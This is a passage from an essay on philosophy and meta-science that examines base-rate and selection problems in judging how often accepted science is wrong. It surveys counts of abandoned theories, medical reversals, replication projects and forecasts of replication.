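Survivorship bias is the same error with the outcomes reversed, because the sample contains only the cases that lasted. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked on estimating the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage to those that returned. The planes hit in the worst places had not come back, so finding few holes near the engines of the returning planes could mean that hits there usually brought a plane down.

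Collections of scientific successes are also selected samples. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, consider a realist who samples the theories now accepted in mature sciences and finds that nearly all of them are successful. Scientists chose those theories largely because they were successful, so the sample would look the same whether or not success had anything to do with truth. Richet's catalogue of scientific triumphs, offered against Brunetière, is no better a sample than Crichton's list of disasters.

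### Errors that nobody has found

Lists of failed theories leave out the false ones that scientists still accept. The number left out depends on how good scientists in a field are at finding their mistakes.

Two hypothetical fields have each accepted 100 theories. In the first, which has decisive tests, ten theories are false and scientists have identified nine of them. In the second, which has no decisive tests, forty are false and scientists have identified four. A historian would list more than twice as many errors for the first field, although the second has four times as many false theories.

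Physics may supply so many famous failures partly because physicists are good at discovering them. In a field where people settle disputes by argument, they may rarely be able to show conclusively that an accepted theory was wrong, so the field's clean record would be weak evidence of good judgement. It would not be evidence of bad judgement either, because people in the field may have made few errors.

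Selection on the outcome and undetected errors distort estimates of how often experts are wrong, in opposite directions. A list of failures leaves out the accepted theories that were right, which makes experts look worse than they are, and the accepted theories that are wrong but still believed, which makes them look better. In the second field, a reader who hears only about the four known errors may decide that its experts are usually mistaken, while a reader who divides four by 100 will decide that they are mistaken 4% of the time. The true figure of 40% lies between these, and the two distortions would cancel only by luck.

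Errors also take time to find. Geologists needed half a century to give up fixed continents. If few recent theories have failed, that could partly be because critics have had little time to find errors, though realists may take it as a sign of progress. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) adds that historical records are incomplete, with gaps that are not random. Any rate historians calculate from these records will probably be biased, and there is no clear way to work out by how much.

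### The number that both arguments need

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy, and Lewis then made the same complaint about its rival. Magnus and Callender combined the two criticisms. They begin with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 get a positive result and only one of them is ill. People who hear that the false-positive rate is 5% tend to think that a positive result means a 95% chance of illness, but the chance is about 2%. Studies have found this mistake among doctors as well as students.

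On their reading, the no-miracles argument has the same structure. A true theory would very probably be successful and a false one very probably would not, so a successful theory is very probably true. This conclusion doesn't follow without a premise about the share of true theories in the population. If realists can learn that share independently, they don't need the no-miracles argument, and if they can't, they have to assume that true theories are reasonably common, which their opponents deny.

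Pessimists also need to know the base rate of true theories. Magnus and Callender compare them to someone who pours half the balls from an urn into a second urn and draws only from the second. The result applies to the first urn only if both have the same mixture of colours. Past theories are like the second urn, and the two sides dispute whether present theories contain the same share of true ones. Even a random sample of past theories would therefore not settle the matter.

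They also doubt that anyone could count the population of theories. Scientists reformulated Newton's mechanics many times, for example, and it is unclear how many theories that makes. Past theories can therefore give a realist reason to lower their estimates but cannot compel them to, because a realist can always choose a base rate that preserves the link between success and truth.

Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up "wholesale" arguments about science in general and keep "retail" ones about particular things. For example, physicists argued for atoms from Perrin's experiments, not on the grounds that most atomic theories turn out to be true. Some retail arguments do depend on base rates, but scientists can often measure them. To claim they had found the W particle, physicists had to know how often other processes would produce similar events in their detectors,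 and they could estimate this from well-tested theories of those processes.

This advice weakens both the argument from famous errors and the reassurance that experts are usually right. They depend on a general rate, and evidence about the particular theory is usually a better guide when there is any. When there is little direct evidence about a theory, fewer retail arguments are available, so not knowing the general rate matters more.

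### Replies to the base-rate objection

Worrall replies that Magnus and Callender have refuted arguments that nobody should have made. Scientists do not choose theories at random, so when Arago found Poisson's bright spot, the share of true theories in chemistry or biology had no bearing on what the spot showed about light. It seemed implausible that Fresnel's theory could predict such a surprising result without being somehow on the right track. Worrall says this judgement makes realism the default position but cannot be turned into a calculation. He adds that the retail arguments depend on the same intuition, since physicists believed in atoms because Perrin's results would otherwise have been an extraordinary coincidence.

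Worrall treats the pessimistic induction similarly. He argues that most accepted theories have not failed, because claims such as "water is made of hydrogen and oxygen" survive when deeper theories change. But every fundamental theory in mature science has at least one predecessor that contradicts it. Worrall thinks realists have to meet this challenge, which doesn't depend on an inference about proportions.

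This defence works, but Worrall avoids the fallacy by giving up any claim about how probable a theory is, and he says that nothing stronger is available. He also limits the intuition to unified theories that nobody tailored to the data, and anyone who judges a theory to be of that kind already considers it more plausible than most of its rivals. Magnus and Callender would reply that the intuition is just the base-rate fallacy. Worrall reports that he understands the fallacy and still has the intuition, but his report is weak evidence against their reply.

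Psillos tried to show that people can sometimes reasonably ignore base rates, using a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.15 × 0.80 divided by (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20), or 41%, although most people say 80%. Psillos suggested, among other things, that a base rate matters only if it helps to explain the result, and that falsehood does not explain a theory's success.

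Dyck's answer seems decisive. Health does not explain a positive blood test either, so by the same rule a doctor would have to ignore how rare a disease is and diagnose it in everyone who tests positive. Psillos also thought that scientists may be cautious enough that very few false theories succeed. Dyck replies that if one theory in 1,000 is true, a successful theory would have a 9% chance of being true even if only 1% of false theories succeeded.

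In *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, Henderson (2017) objects that the accusation that the argument commits this fallacy assumes a random sample. A patient whose doctor orders a test because of symptoms is more likely to be ill than a randomly chosen person, so the rate of illness in the whole population is the wrong starting point. The theories that scientists bother to test are also a selected group.

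She is right about the population, and her point counts against estimating present experts' error rate from every theory anyone ever held. But it does not supply the missing base rate. Suppose one theory in 1,000 is true and scientists' selection multiplies the odds of truth by ten. With the test from the table, a successful theory then has a 16% chance of being true, compared with 2% without the selection. As Dyck points out, moving to a narrower group of theories replaces one unknown base rate with another.

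Devitt, in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy*, narrows the group further, saying that realists defend only well-established theories, which scientists have thoroughly tested and accepted. All of these are successful, including any that are false, because scientists would not have accepted them otherwise. He concludes that success cannot distinguish the true theories from the false ones within this group, and that realists cannot have neglected the share of true theories in it, because that share is what they claim to know.

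Devitt clears realists of the fallacy, but he says their claim still lacks the support it needs, and he considers the no-miracles argument weak for other reasons. His point also matters for the argument from famous errors. If every accepted theory has passed the same filter, passing it does not help us tell which of them are wrong. To judge whether a particular theory is wrong, we need the group's error rate or further evidence about that theory.

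Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to obtain a base rate in 2018, which *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory* (Dyck and Nyström, 2025) discusses. Let *s* be the share of all tested theories in a field that succeed, and *k* the highest rate at which false theories succeed. True theories contribute at most their own share of the total to *s*, and false ones contribute at most *k*, so the share of true theories must be at least *s* − *k*. If 40% of tested theories succeed and false ones succeed at most 5% of the time, at least 35% of the tested theories are true, and at least 92% of the successful ones are.

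Florian Boge objected that we can learn little about a new theory from the success of older ones, because it might differ from them in every relevant way. He imagined a group of ancient Greek weather forecasters who had done fairly well, and asked why we should expect the same of a newcomer about whom we know nothing else. Nyström answers that expecting this is ordinary statistical reasoning. Without specific information about the newcomer, the group's record is the best available guide, and a critic who thinks the newcomer differs has to say how.

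Boge's other objection concerns theories that contradict one another. Suppose 40% of a field's theories succeed, but they conflict so much that at most 10% of all its theories can be true. Then at least a third of the false theories must succeed, so *k* cannot be 5%. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but says it counts against the assumption that false theories rarely succeed, not against the logic of the argument.

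This is the only attempt to rescue the no-miracles argument as a calculation that avoids the fallacy, and it does so by using two more numbers. The success rate *s* has to include theories that scientists tested and then forgot, so gaps in the historical records could distort it. Laudan's list seemed to be about the ceiling *k*, but finding *k* requires a count of unsuccessful false theories, which the list omitted. Nyström notes that a rough range for *s* might be enough, since realists need only show that a successful theory's probability of being true is above some threshold. Dyck agrees that estimating such rates may be the best option left, but says that nobody has yet shown how to do it in a way that would convince most philosophers.

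## Attempts to count how often accepted science was wrong

Magnus and Callender doubted that anyone could count theories, but several people have tried. Others have counted something easier, such as published findings or medical treatments. All of them needed a source of cases, a rule for what counts as an error, and enough time for errors to be discovered. Changing any one of these can alter the result severalfold.

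### Sampling theories from reference books

Mizrahi had accused Laudan of cherry-picking, so in 2013 he drew a random sample of theories. He searched for the word "theory" in the Oxford dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics and the Oxford companion to the history of modern science. He found 124 instances and used a random number generator to pick 40. By his classification, scientists still accept 29 of these theories, have abandoned 6 and are debating 5. The failure rate is therefore 15%, or 27.5% if every debated theory turns out to be false.

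Even if the books represent the history of science fairly, 6 failures in a sample of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29% (a 95% interval). Laudan's guess of six to one implies that about 86% of successful past theories were false, which is well above the top of that range.

However, the books may underrepresent abandoned theories. A philosopher welcomed the attempt in Obscure and Confused's *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) but pointed out that three of the four books are guides to present-day science, whose editors have little reason to include discarded theories. The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff made the same objection in a note to *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*. If the books included every surviving theory but only one in five abandoned theories, the 6 abandoned theories in the sample would stand for 30, and about half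 of all settled theories would have failed. The interval of 7% to 29% does not account for this bias because it covers only random sampling error.

The blogger added that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence. Realists and their critics usually argue about fundamental theories, and the blogger thought that a good portion of the sample, but not all of it, was fundamental. The blogger was unfamiliar with several of the theories, including RRKM theory, which predicts the rates of certain chemical reactions.

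After Brad Wray called this work preliminary, Mizrahi repeated it with a wider search in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the history companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries and again sampled 40. Scientists accepted 32 of these, had abandoned 3 (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and were debating 5. The failure rate fell to 7.5%, with an interval of roughly 3% to 20%.

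These 40 entries contain less information than 40 separate theories would, because five of the accepted ones concern ions and would be right or wrong together. Two classifications also look wrong. Embryologists broadly accept epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually instead of existing from the start. Jumping genes appear among the debated entries, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Correcting these classifications would lower the failure rate, so they do not help his case, but they show how much the rate depends on one person's sorting.

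Mizrahi also searched the text of journals from the publisher Springer for "posit", "posited" and "positing". He found 987 articles in the life sciences and 191 in physics, nearly all published between 1982 and 2016, and read 50 random results from each field. He counted 32 things that scientists currently believe in from the life sciences and 42 from physics, and compared those totals with the twelve entries on Laudan's list. This comparison does not give a failure rate, because the totals would have grown if he had read more results, and recent articles are unlikely to posit things that scientists have already abandoned, such as phlogiston. Some of the things he counted, such as red blood cells and solar flares, are observable. He counted the multiverse as a current posit here but as a debated one in his sample from the reference books.

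Mizrahi also compared how often certain words appear in the JSTOR archive of journals. "Phlogiston" nearly disappears at the end of the eighteenth century, while "oxygen" is still used today, and since 1995 more than half of the physics articles published each year have contained the word "field". Mizrahi grants that such patterns do not contradict the pessimist's view of history, but he thinks they count against it. They show that some theories last for centuries, which is a problem only for the claim that all theories fail.

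### The age of the failures

In *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Fahrbach measured scientific work by the number of journal articles instead of counting theories. The number of articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. If the doubling time is *d* years, the share of all articles that appeared in the last *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of 20 years, about 96% of the articles that existed in 2010 had appeared since 1918, and 86% since 1953.

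Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before Fahrbach wrote. By Fahrbach's measure, all of these cases come from about the first 5% of scientific work, so they are a poor sample of science as a whole. He then looked at the last 50 to 80 years and found practically no changes among the most successful theories, such as evolution, the conservation of mass-energy and the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases. He thought a pessimist would struggle to find even one or two counterexamples.

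The formula gives the same result at any date. With a doubling time of 20 years, 80% of all scientific work is always less than about 46 years old. A physicist in 1900 could have noted that four-fifths of all science had been done since 1854, and that physicists had agreed throughout those years that light was a wave in the aether. Wray's objection that earlier scientists could have used the same argument therefore has some force. Fahrbach can reply that the absolute amount of testing also matters, and that there has been far more of it since 1900, but he would need to show how much testing is enough.

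Fahrbach's claim also depends on which theories count as "most successful". Geologists gave up the theory of fixed continents in the 1960s, well within the period he covers. He could say that the theory was never successful enough to count, but he admits that he has no worked-out measure of success, and without one it is easy to reclassify a theory as less successful after it fails. His better evidence is that the theories that replaced Laudan's examples have been stable for decades. Laudan chose those subjects, so Fahrbach could not pick ones that favored his argument, although he sets aside a few, such as humoral medicine, that have no obvious successor.

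### Failures of whole fields

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a rougher estimate in his 2014 Slate Star Codex post *How Common Are Science Failures?* He wanted to know how seriously a layman should take the possibility that nearly all climate scientists are wrong to think that humans are warming the planet, so he asked how often whole fields had failed in that way before.

Alexander counted a failure only if it met four conditions. It had to have happened after 1900 and involved one of the fundamental theories of a field. Scientists had to have stubbornly resisted the correct view even though it was well known and a large group, mostly outside the scientific establishment, was pressing for it. And everyone had to agree now that the scientists were wrong. He could think of three such failures: Lysenko's theory of heredity, which the Soviet government imposed on its biologists; Freudian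 psychoanalysis, which dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980; and behaviourism in psychology, which in its strong form denied that thoughts and emotions exist.

He supposed that there were about 50 fields of similar importance, each with room for five such theories in a century, for a total of 250. Three failures in 250 is 1.2%. He then added three current theories that he strongly suspected were failures but declined to name, and doubled that number because he might have caught only half of the undetected failures. That raised the count to nine and the rate to 3.6%.

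The 250 is a guess, so it is worth seeing what happens if it is wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Failures counted | Out of 125 | Out of 250 | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that everyone now recognises | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 6, with those he suspected | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 9, with those he might have missed | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

The rate stays below 10% throughout, so the guess about the denominator matters less than the conditions for counting a case. The aether does not count, because physicists had no developed rival to resist before 1905. Fixed continents probably do not count either, since Wegener's theory was well known but had no large outside movement behind it. Stress as the cause of ulcers does not count because it was not a fundamental theory of medicine. Three of the best-known expert errors therefore add nothing to the total. Alexander's conditions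 were sensible for his question, which was how often a field stubbornly suppresses a known truth, but his 1.2% does not measure how often accepted theories are false.

A commenter, Oligopsony, pointed out that two of the three failures came from a field Alexander knew particularly well and that the third was notorious. This may be the most serious objection to the estimate. If Alexander could recognise failures only in psychiatry and psychology, those two cases should be divided by the ten theories he allotted to those fields, which gives a rate of 20%. He expected psychology to do worse than climate science because it is a much fuzzier subject, and he may be right. But a list compiled from his memory cannot show whether a field has no failures or he just knows less about it.

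### Claims that nearly everyone accepts

Vickers looks instead for claims that are safe from revision. His criterion is 95% agreement, and he says that science has never overturned a claim that met it. Most of his examples are modest in scope, so someone can accept them without believing that current fundamental physics will last.

People need to know what scientists think to apply his criterion, so Vickers has also worked on measuring it. In June 2023 he and his colleagues, a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists, invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate their agreement with a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Each invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and the survey took about ten seconds. About a third of the scientists (6,807) replied, which is a high rate for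 an emailed survey, though the other two-thirds may have had different views. The survey measures only agreement, and whether agreement at that level guarantees truth is a historical question.

As a historical claim, "never overturned" means zero failures, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many claims met the criterion. If 30 independent claims had met it and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 300 claims, the limit would be about 1%. Vickers has not compiled a list of claims that met the criterion. A list of claims that scientists accept today would not work, because it would exclude any that had been overturned. A fair test would start with the claims that met the criterion in, say, 1930 and follow them forward.

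Nobody surveyed scientists in 1930, so a historian would have to estimate the level of agreement from what they wrote, which leaves room for hindsight. The theory of fixed continents looks like an obvious counterexample, but a defender of Vickers can argue that agreement never reached 95%, because respected geologists such as Arthur Holmes and Alexander du Toit supported drift. This may well be true, but people tend to look much harder for dissenters when they already know that the majority was wrong. Surveys like the one on Covid-19 would remove the problem for future historians, because they record the level of agreement before anyone knows which claims will fail.

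### Highly cited clinical studies

Medicine offers better data than the history of physics, because journals publish thousands of comparable studies and other researchers often retest the same treatment. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, began with every article from 1990 to 2003 that had appeared in a leading medical journal and been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these 115 articles, 49 were original studies of whether a treatment or preventive measure worked, and 45 of those claimed that it did.

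He then searched for later or simultaneous studies of the same question that were similar in size, larger, or better controlled. If these found that the treatment did not work, he called the original contradicted. If they found that it worked but reduced the risk by half as much or less, or that the benefit was brief or limited to certain settings, he classified the original as having reported a stronger effect. A second investigator classified the studies independently and agreed closely.

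"Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research" (Ioannidis, 2005) compared 45 highly cited studies that had reported an effective medical intervention with later studies that were larger or better controlled. The later studies contradicted 7 of the 45 and found weaker effects for another 7. They replicated 20, and 11 remained largely unchallenged. One of the contradicted studies had followed 48,470 nurses and found that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women against heart disease. Two later randomised trials found no such protection, and one of them found that the therapy increased the risk.

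This study's error rate depends on how one counts. Later research contradicted 16% of the 45 studies it examined, and either contradicted or found weaker effects for 31%. That second figure rises to 41% if one counts only the 34 studies that someone retested. Ruhmkorff uses the 41% figure but cautions that researchers sometimes leave a study unchallenged because it seems definitive, which would make 41% too high. With only 34 retested studies, chance alone leaves a range of about 26% to 58%.

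Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 non-randomised studies but only 9 of the 39 randomised trials, and those 9 tended to be small. For comparison, Ioannidis also examined less-cited articles from the same journals and years. Of the 30 that reported a benefit and had been retested, later research contradicted or weakened 10, so highly cited findings were not less likely to fail, or much more likely.

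Ruhmkorff criticized Ioannidis's rule for weaker effects because it lets the order of publication decide whether two results agree. If one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 10% and a later one finds 65%, the later study counts as a replication, but if the larger estimate came first, the later study counts against the original. He also thought that the 14-year window probably made the error rate look too low, since some studies had not yet faced a rigorous test when Ioannidis stopped counting.

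Ioannidis says that citations measure how much attention a study received and that some may be critical, so a high citation count does not show that doctors accepted the finding. Most of the 45 studies he examined were early evidence on an open question, so their failure rate does not measure how often doctors as a community accepted something false.

### Treatments that doctors already used

Studies of medical reversals come closer to measuring acceptance because they look at treatments in regular use. *In the Literature*, a 2013 article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, reports an early count. Of 35 articles in the 2009 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested the standard of care, 16 (46%) contradicted it. The 16 included trials of a screening test for prostate cancer and of a procedure for opening narrowed arteries in patients with stable chest pain.

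Vinay Prasad and his colleagues then extended the count to ten years of the same journal, 2001 to 2010, in *A decade of reversal* (2013). They found 1,344 articles that tested a medical practice, but most were about new treatments and only 363 tested something doctors already did. According to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*, 146 of these 363 found the existing practice no better than a lesser alternative, 138 reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. Reversals therefore made up 40% of the tests of existing practice, 51% of those that were conclusive, and 11% of all the articles.

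Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) summarised the study for hospital managers as showing that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. The study does not support that. Trials are expensive, and researchers have most reason to run one on an established treatment when they already doubt it. Editors of a leading journal may also prefer trials that overturn an accepted practice. The 363 practices in the study were therefore already under suspicion. Nobody knows how many of the treatments that no one thought worth testing are ineffective. The rate could be lower, because those treatments seem obviously to work, or higher, because some have escaped scrutiny.

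Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among more than 3,000 trials, or about 13%. Those trials include tests of new treatments, so the 13% is comparable to the earlier 11%, not the 40%. Comparing it with the 40% could easily give the false impression that medicine had become three times more reliable.

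The choice of field and denominator can change the rate considerably, as studies of cancer medicine show. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers 1,542 randomised trials published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, of which 495 concerned established practices. It lists 64 reversals, which is 4% of all the trials and 13% of those on established practices. The researchers also checked their candidates against systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from many trials. Reviews confirmed 20 of the candidate reversals, refuted 4 and were inconclusive about 3, while 41 had no suitable review. The apparent reversal was therefore wrong in 4 of the 24 cases with conclusive reviews. Some of the 146 reversals on the earlier list may have been wrong in the same way.

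### Repeating published experiments

Since 2015, large teams have tested samples of published findings by repeating the experiments. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Almost all of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. The original effect fell within the repeat's 95% confidence interval in 47% of cases, and the replicating teams judged 39% of the repeats successful.

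Colin Camerer, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original in 11. Two years later, Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* and found such an effect in 13. Across these 21, the repeated effects were on average about half as large as the originals.

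Results in laboratory biology have been no better. Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) tried to repeat 193 experiments from well-known papers in cancer biology but could complete only 50, partly because the papers left out details and some of the original authors did not help. About 46% of the effects they tested met more of the team's replication criteria than they failed, and the median effect was 85% smaller than the original. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of more than 50 laboratories, reported that between 15% and 45% of the Brazilian biomedical experiments it repeated had replicated, depending on which of five criteria one used. The most recent large project, the American SCORE programme, reported in 2026 on claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half replicated.

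A failed repeat does not prove that the original was wrong. The second team may have used different participants or materials, or simply been unlucky. A successful repeat can also mislead, because it may reproduce an artefact of the method. Chance and differences between studies less easily explain why effects consistently shrank, which is what one would expect if journals preferred striking results. However, many of these findings were supported only by their original authors' work. A psychologist who read one in 2008 and waited for further evidence had not accepted it, so a replication rate of 36% does not mean that 64% of what psychologists believed was wrong.

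### Error bars on physical constants

Physicists state how uncertain their measurements are, so historians can check whether the measurements were as accurate as claimed. Fischhoff, who had begun the research on hindsight bias a decade earlier, did this with Max Henrion in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986). They compared old measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise ones, and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small.

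In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 km per second, with a margin of 4. The modern value is 299,792 km per second. Birge's figure was very accurate, with an error of only about one part in 18,000, but that error was four times his margin, so he had been too confident in it. Setting a margin requires judging the chance of an unknown fault in the apparatus, and Henrion and Fischhoff compared such overly narrow margins to the overconfidence that psychologists find when people state probabilities.

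Of the counts here, theirs bears most directly on experts' confidence, because they compared what scientists claimed to know with what turned out to be true. It also covers the most favourable conditions for judgement, because physicists can measure the same quantity repeatedly by different methods. Experts could do worse where they get less feedback, but habitually stating margins of error that are too narrow does not show that they accept false theories.

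### Why a local count may work where a global one fails

Ruhmkorff thinks that counts can support pessimism within one field and method, but not about science in general. One of his reasons is that inferring from past theories to present ones treats theories like independent draws from a large population. But rival theories of the same subject exclude one another, so refuting one makes the others more likely. He compares this to a detective who finds that the first five suspects have alibis. It would be absurd to conclude by induction that nobody committed the murder, because each alibi increases suspicion of the remaining suspects.

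A pessimist can answer that the true theory may not be among the candidates. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn that held 99 white balls, for false theories, and one red ball, for the true one. Before any draws, there is a 10% chance that the red ball has leaked out. Each white ball drawn raises that chance, which reaches 18% after 50 white balls, 53% after 90 and 92% after 99. The case for pessimism can therefore outweigh the progress made by eliminating false theories. But the results depend on the initial 10%, which cannot be estimated from the historical record. Scientists also don't begin with a complete list of candidates.

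The optimist is partly right, because in the same urn the chance that the next ball is red rises from 0.9% at the start to 4.7% after 90 white balls and 8.3% after 99. A long run of failures can therefore make it more likely both that the next theory is true and that nobody has thought of the true theory.

Ruhmkorff also objects that the global argument undermines itself. Induction is one of the methods of science, so if the record shows that those methods are unreliable, it counts against the induction that led to that conclusion.

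A local induction from Ioannidis's figures avoids most of the problems with counting failed theories. About 41% of early, highly cited clinical findings conflicted with later research, so we should be less confident in new findings of the same kind. Published studies are easier to count than theories, and medical methods did not change drastically between 1990 and 2003. The conclusion concerns only first findings on a question, so it allows for progress through further testing. Ioannidis also identified likely causes of the errors, such as small samples and a lack of randomisation, which makes it more reasonable to expect similar errors in other studies with the same faults.

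The conclusion is narrow and gives no reason to doubt the germ theory of disease, or a drug that has passed several large trials. Ruhmkorff describes how researchers could assemble enough local inductions to cover all of science, by asking historians in each field which theories scientists accepted and when they gave them up. Researchers could then count theories that nobody has refuted yet by using the statistics of survival studies, which include data from patients who are still alive at the end. But he argues that even uniformly bad results would not justify distrusting everything, because the researchers would still have to rely on the methods they used to count.

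His argument from elimination helps only where scientists eliminate theories. In a field with no decisive tests, they cannot rule any out, so the number of candidate theories stays the same however long research continues.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The table collects the main results. Each rate is the share of cases that went wrong by the rule in the third column.

| Count | Cases | What counted as an error | Result |
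|---|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi's 2013 sample | 40 theories from reference books | Scientists have abandoned it | 15% |
| Mizrahi's later sample | 40 entries from reference books | Scientists have abandoned it | 7.5% |
| Slate Star Codex | 250 supposed major theories since 1900 | The field resisted a known truth | 1.2%, raised to 3.6% |
| Vickers | Claims with 95% agreement | Science overturned it | None, out of an unknown number |
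| Ioannidis | 45 famous clinical studies | Later research found no effect or a much weaker one | 31%, or 41% of those retested |
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 tests of existing treatments | The treatment was no better than a lesser one | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Over 3,000 trials of new and existing treatments | A trial overturned an existing treatment | About 13% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 trials of existing cancer practices | A trial overturned the practice | 13% |
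| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | The repeat found no significant effect | 64% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2016 | 18 economics experiments | The repeat found no significant effect | 39% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | The repeat found no significant effect | 38% |
| Errington and colleagues | Effects from 50 cancer biology experiments | The effect did not pass most criteria | About 54% |
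| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | Biomedical experiments | The repeat failed a chosen criterion | 55% to 85% |
| SCORE | 164 social and behavioural science papers | The repeat did not support the claim | About half |

Fahrbach, and Henrion and Fischhoff, are missing because they did not produce a rate of this kind.

An average of these figures would be meaningless. One theory can support thousands of findings and hundreds of treatments, and it may survive when many of them fail. When a drug fails in trials, for example, the theory of the disease usually stays the same. The average would also depend on what people find convenient to count. Ten more replication projects in psychology would raise it without revealing anything new about chemistry.

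Reference books probably understate the error rate because they favour theories that survived, while trials of existing treatments probably overstate it because they favour treatments that someone already doubted. Correcting each figure would require knowing how many cases the method left out, and for most of the counts nobody does. Still, the rough pattern makes sense, with high rates for single studies and low rates for textbook theories, which have passed many more tests. The figures for theories are the least trustworthy in the table, however.

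All these methods rely on later and better evidence to identify an error, so none of them covers the theories that matter most to the argument from famous errors, those that experts accept before any decisive test. Psychoanalysis, which dominated psychiatry for half a century with little systematic testing, is perhaps the nearest case in any of the counts, but it is only one case, and Alexander chose it because it failed. A proper count would list theories just before their first decisive test, with the degree of expert support for each, and then record how many passed. It would include the Higgs boson, which most particle physicists expected before experimenters found it in 2012, as a success, and every widely expected particle that never appeared as a failure.

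## Judgements made without knowledge of the outcome

Researchers could also start a proper count of experts' errors today by listing theories that are still open and recording how confident experts are in each one. These foresight judgements avoid both hindsight bias and selection on the outcome, because nobody yet knows which theories will fail.

Some bias remains, because someone still chooses the questions, and those that are never answered are not counted. The main drawback is the wait for an outcome, which can last decades for a theory, so researchers have mostly collected forecasts about single experiments.

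Forecasters are accurate if the outcomes they think likely tend to happen. They are calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the outcomes they give a 70% chance come true. People who argue from famous errors are mostly complaining about calibration, since they claim that experts are confident more often than they are right.

### Betting on replications

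Some of the teams that repeated published experiments also asked other researchers to forecast the results. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers trade contracts that paid a dollar if a psychology study replicated and nothing if it didn't. A trader who thinks the chance of replication is 60% expects to gain by buying at 50 cents, so the final price is a rough measure of how likely the group thinks replication is. The traders also gave their own estimates in a survey before the market opened.

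Market prices correctly predicted whether a study would replicate for 71% of the 41 studies with results, counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success. The survey average was correct for 58%. Only 16 of the 41 studies replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been correct for 61%, and the market got only four more studies right than that.

The traders were also too optimistic. The table compares the average final price with the share of studies that replicated in this project and in the two that Camerer and colleagues ran later.

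| Project | Average market forecast | Studies that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 55% | 39% |
| Economics, 2016 | 75% | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 63% | 62% |

In the 2018 project the traders were right on average and good at telling which studies would replicate, with a correlation of 0.84 between prices and outcomes. With only 21 studies, some of that success may be luck. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects and found that markets correctly predicted 73% of them. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for surveys, so asking people was nearly as informative as having them bet.

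Part of this skill doesn't require scientific training. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) described 27 social science findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology and asked them to predict which would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The 73% figure came from a different set of studies, so the gap between 67% and 73% does not measure what expertise adds.

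Experts did much worse in one test from cancer biology. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts for the first replications in the project that Errington and colleagues later completed. On average, researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five repeats with results found one. If the chance had been 75% each time and the five were independent, all five would fail to find an effect about once in a thousand tries. More highly cited researchers were more accurate, but those with more expertise on the specific topic were less accurate. Five studies are very few, and some forecasters may have underestimated how hard it is to repeat laboratory work rather than overrated the original finding.

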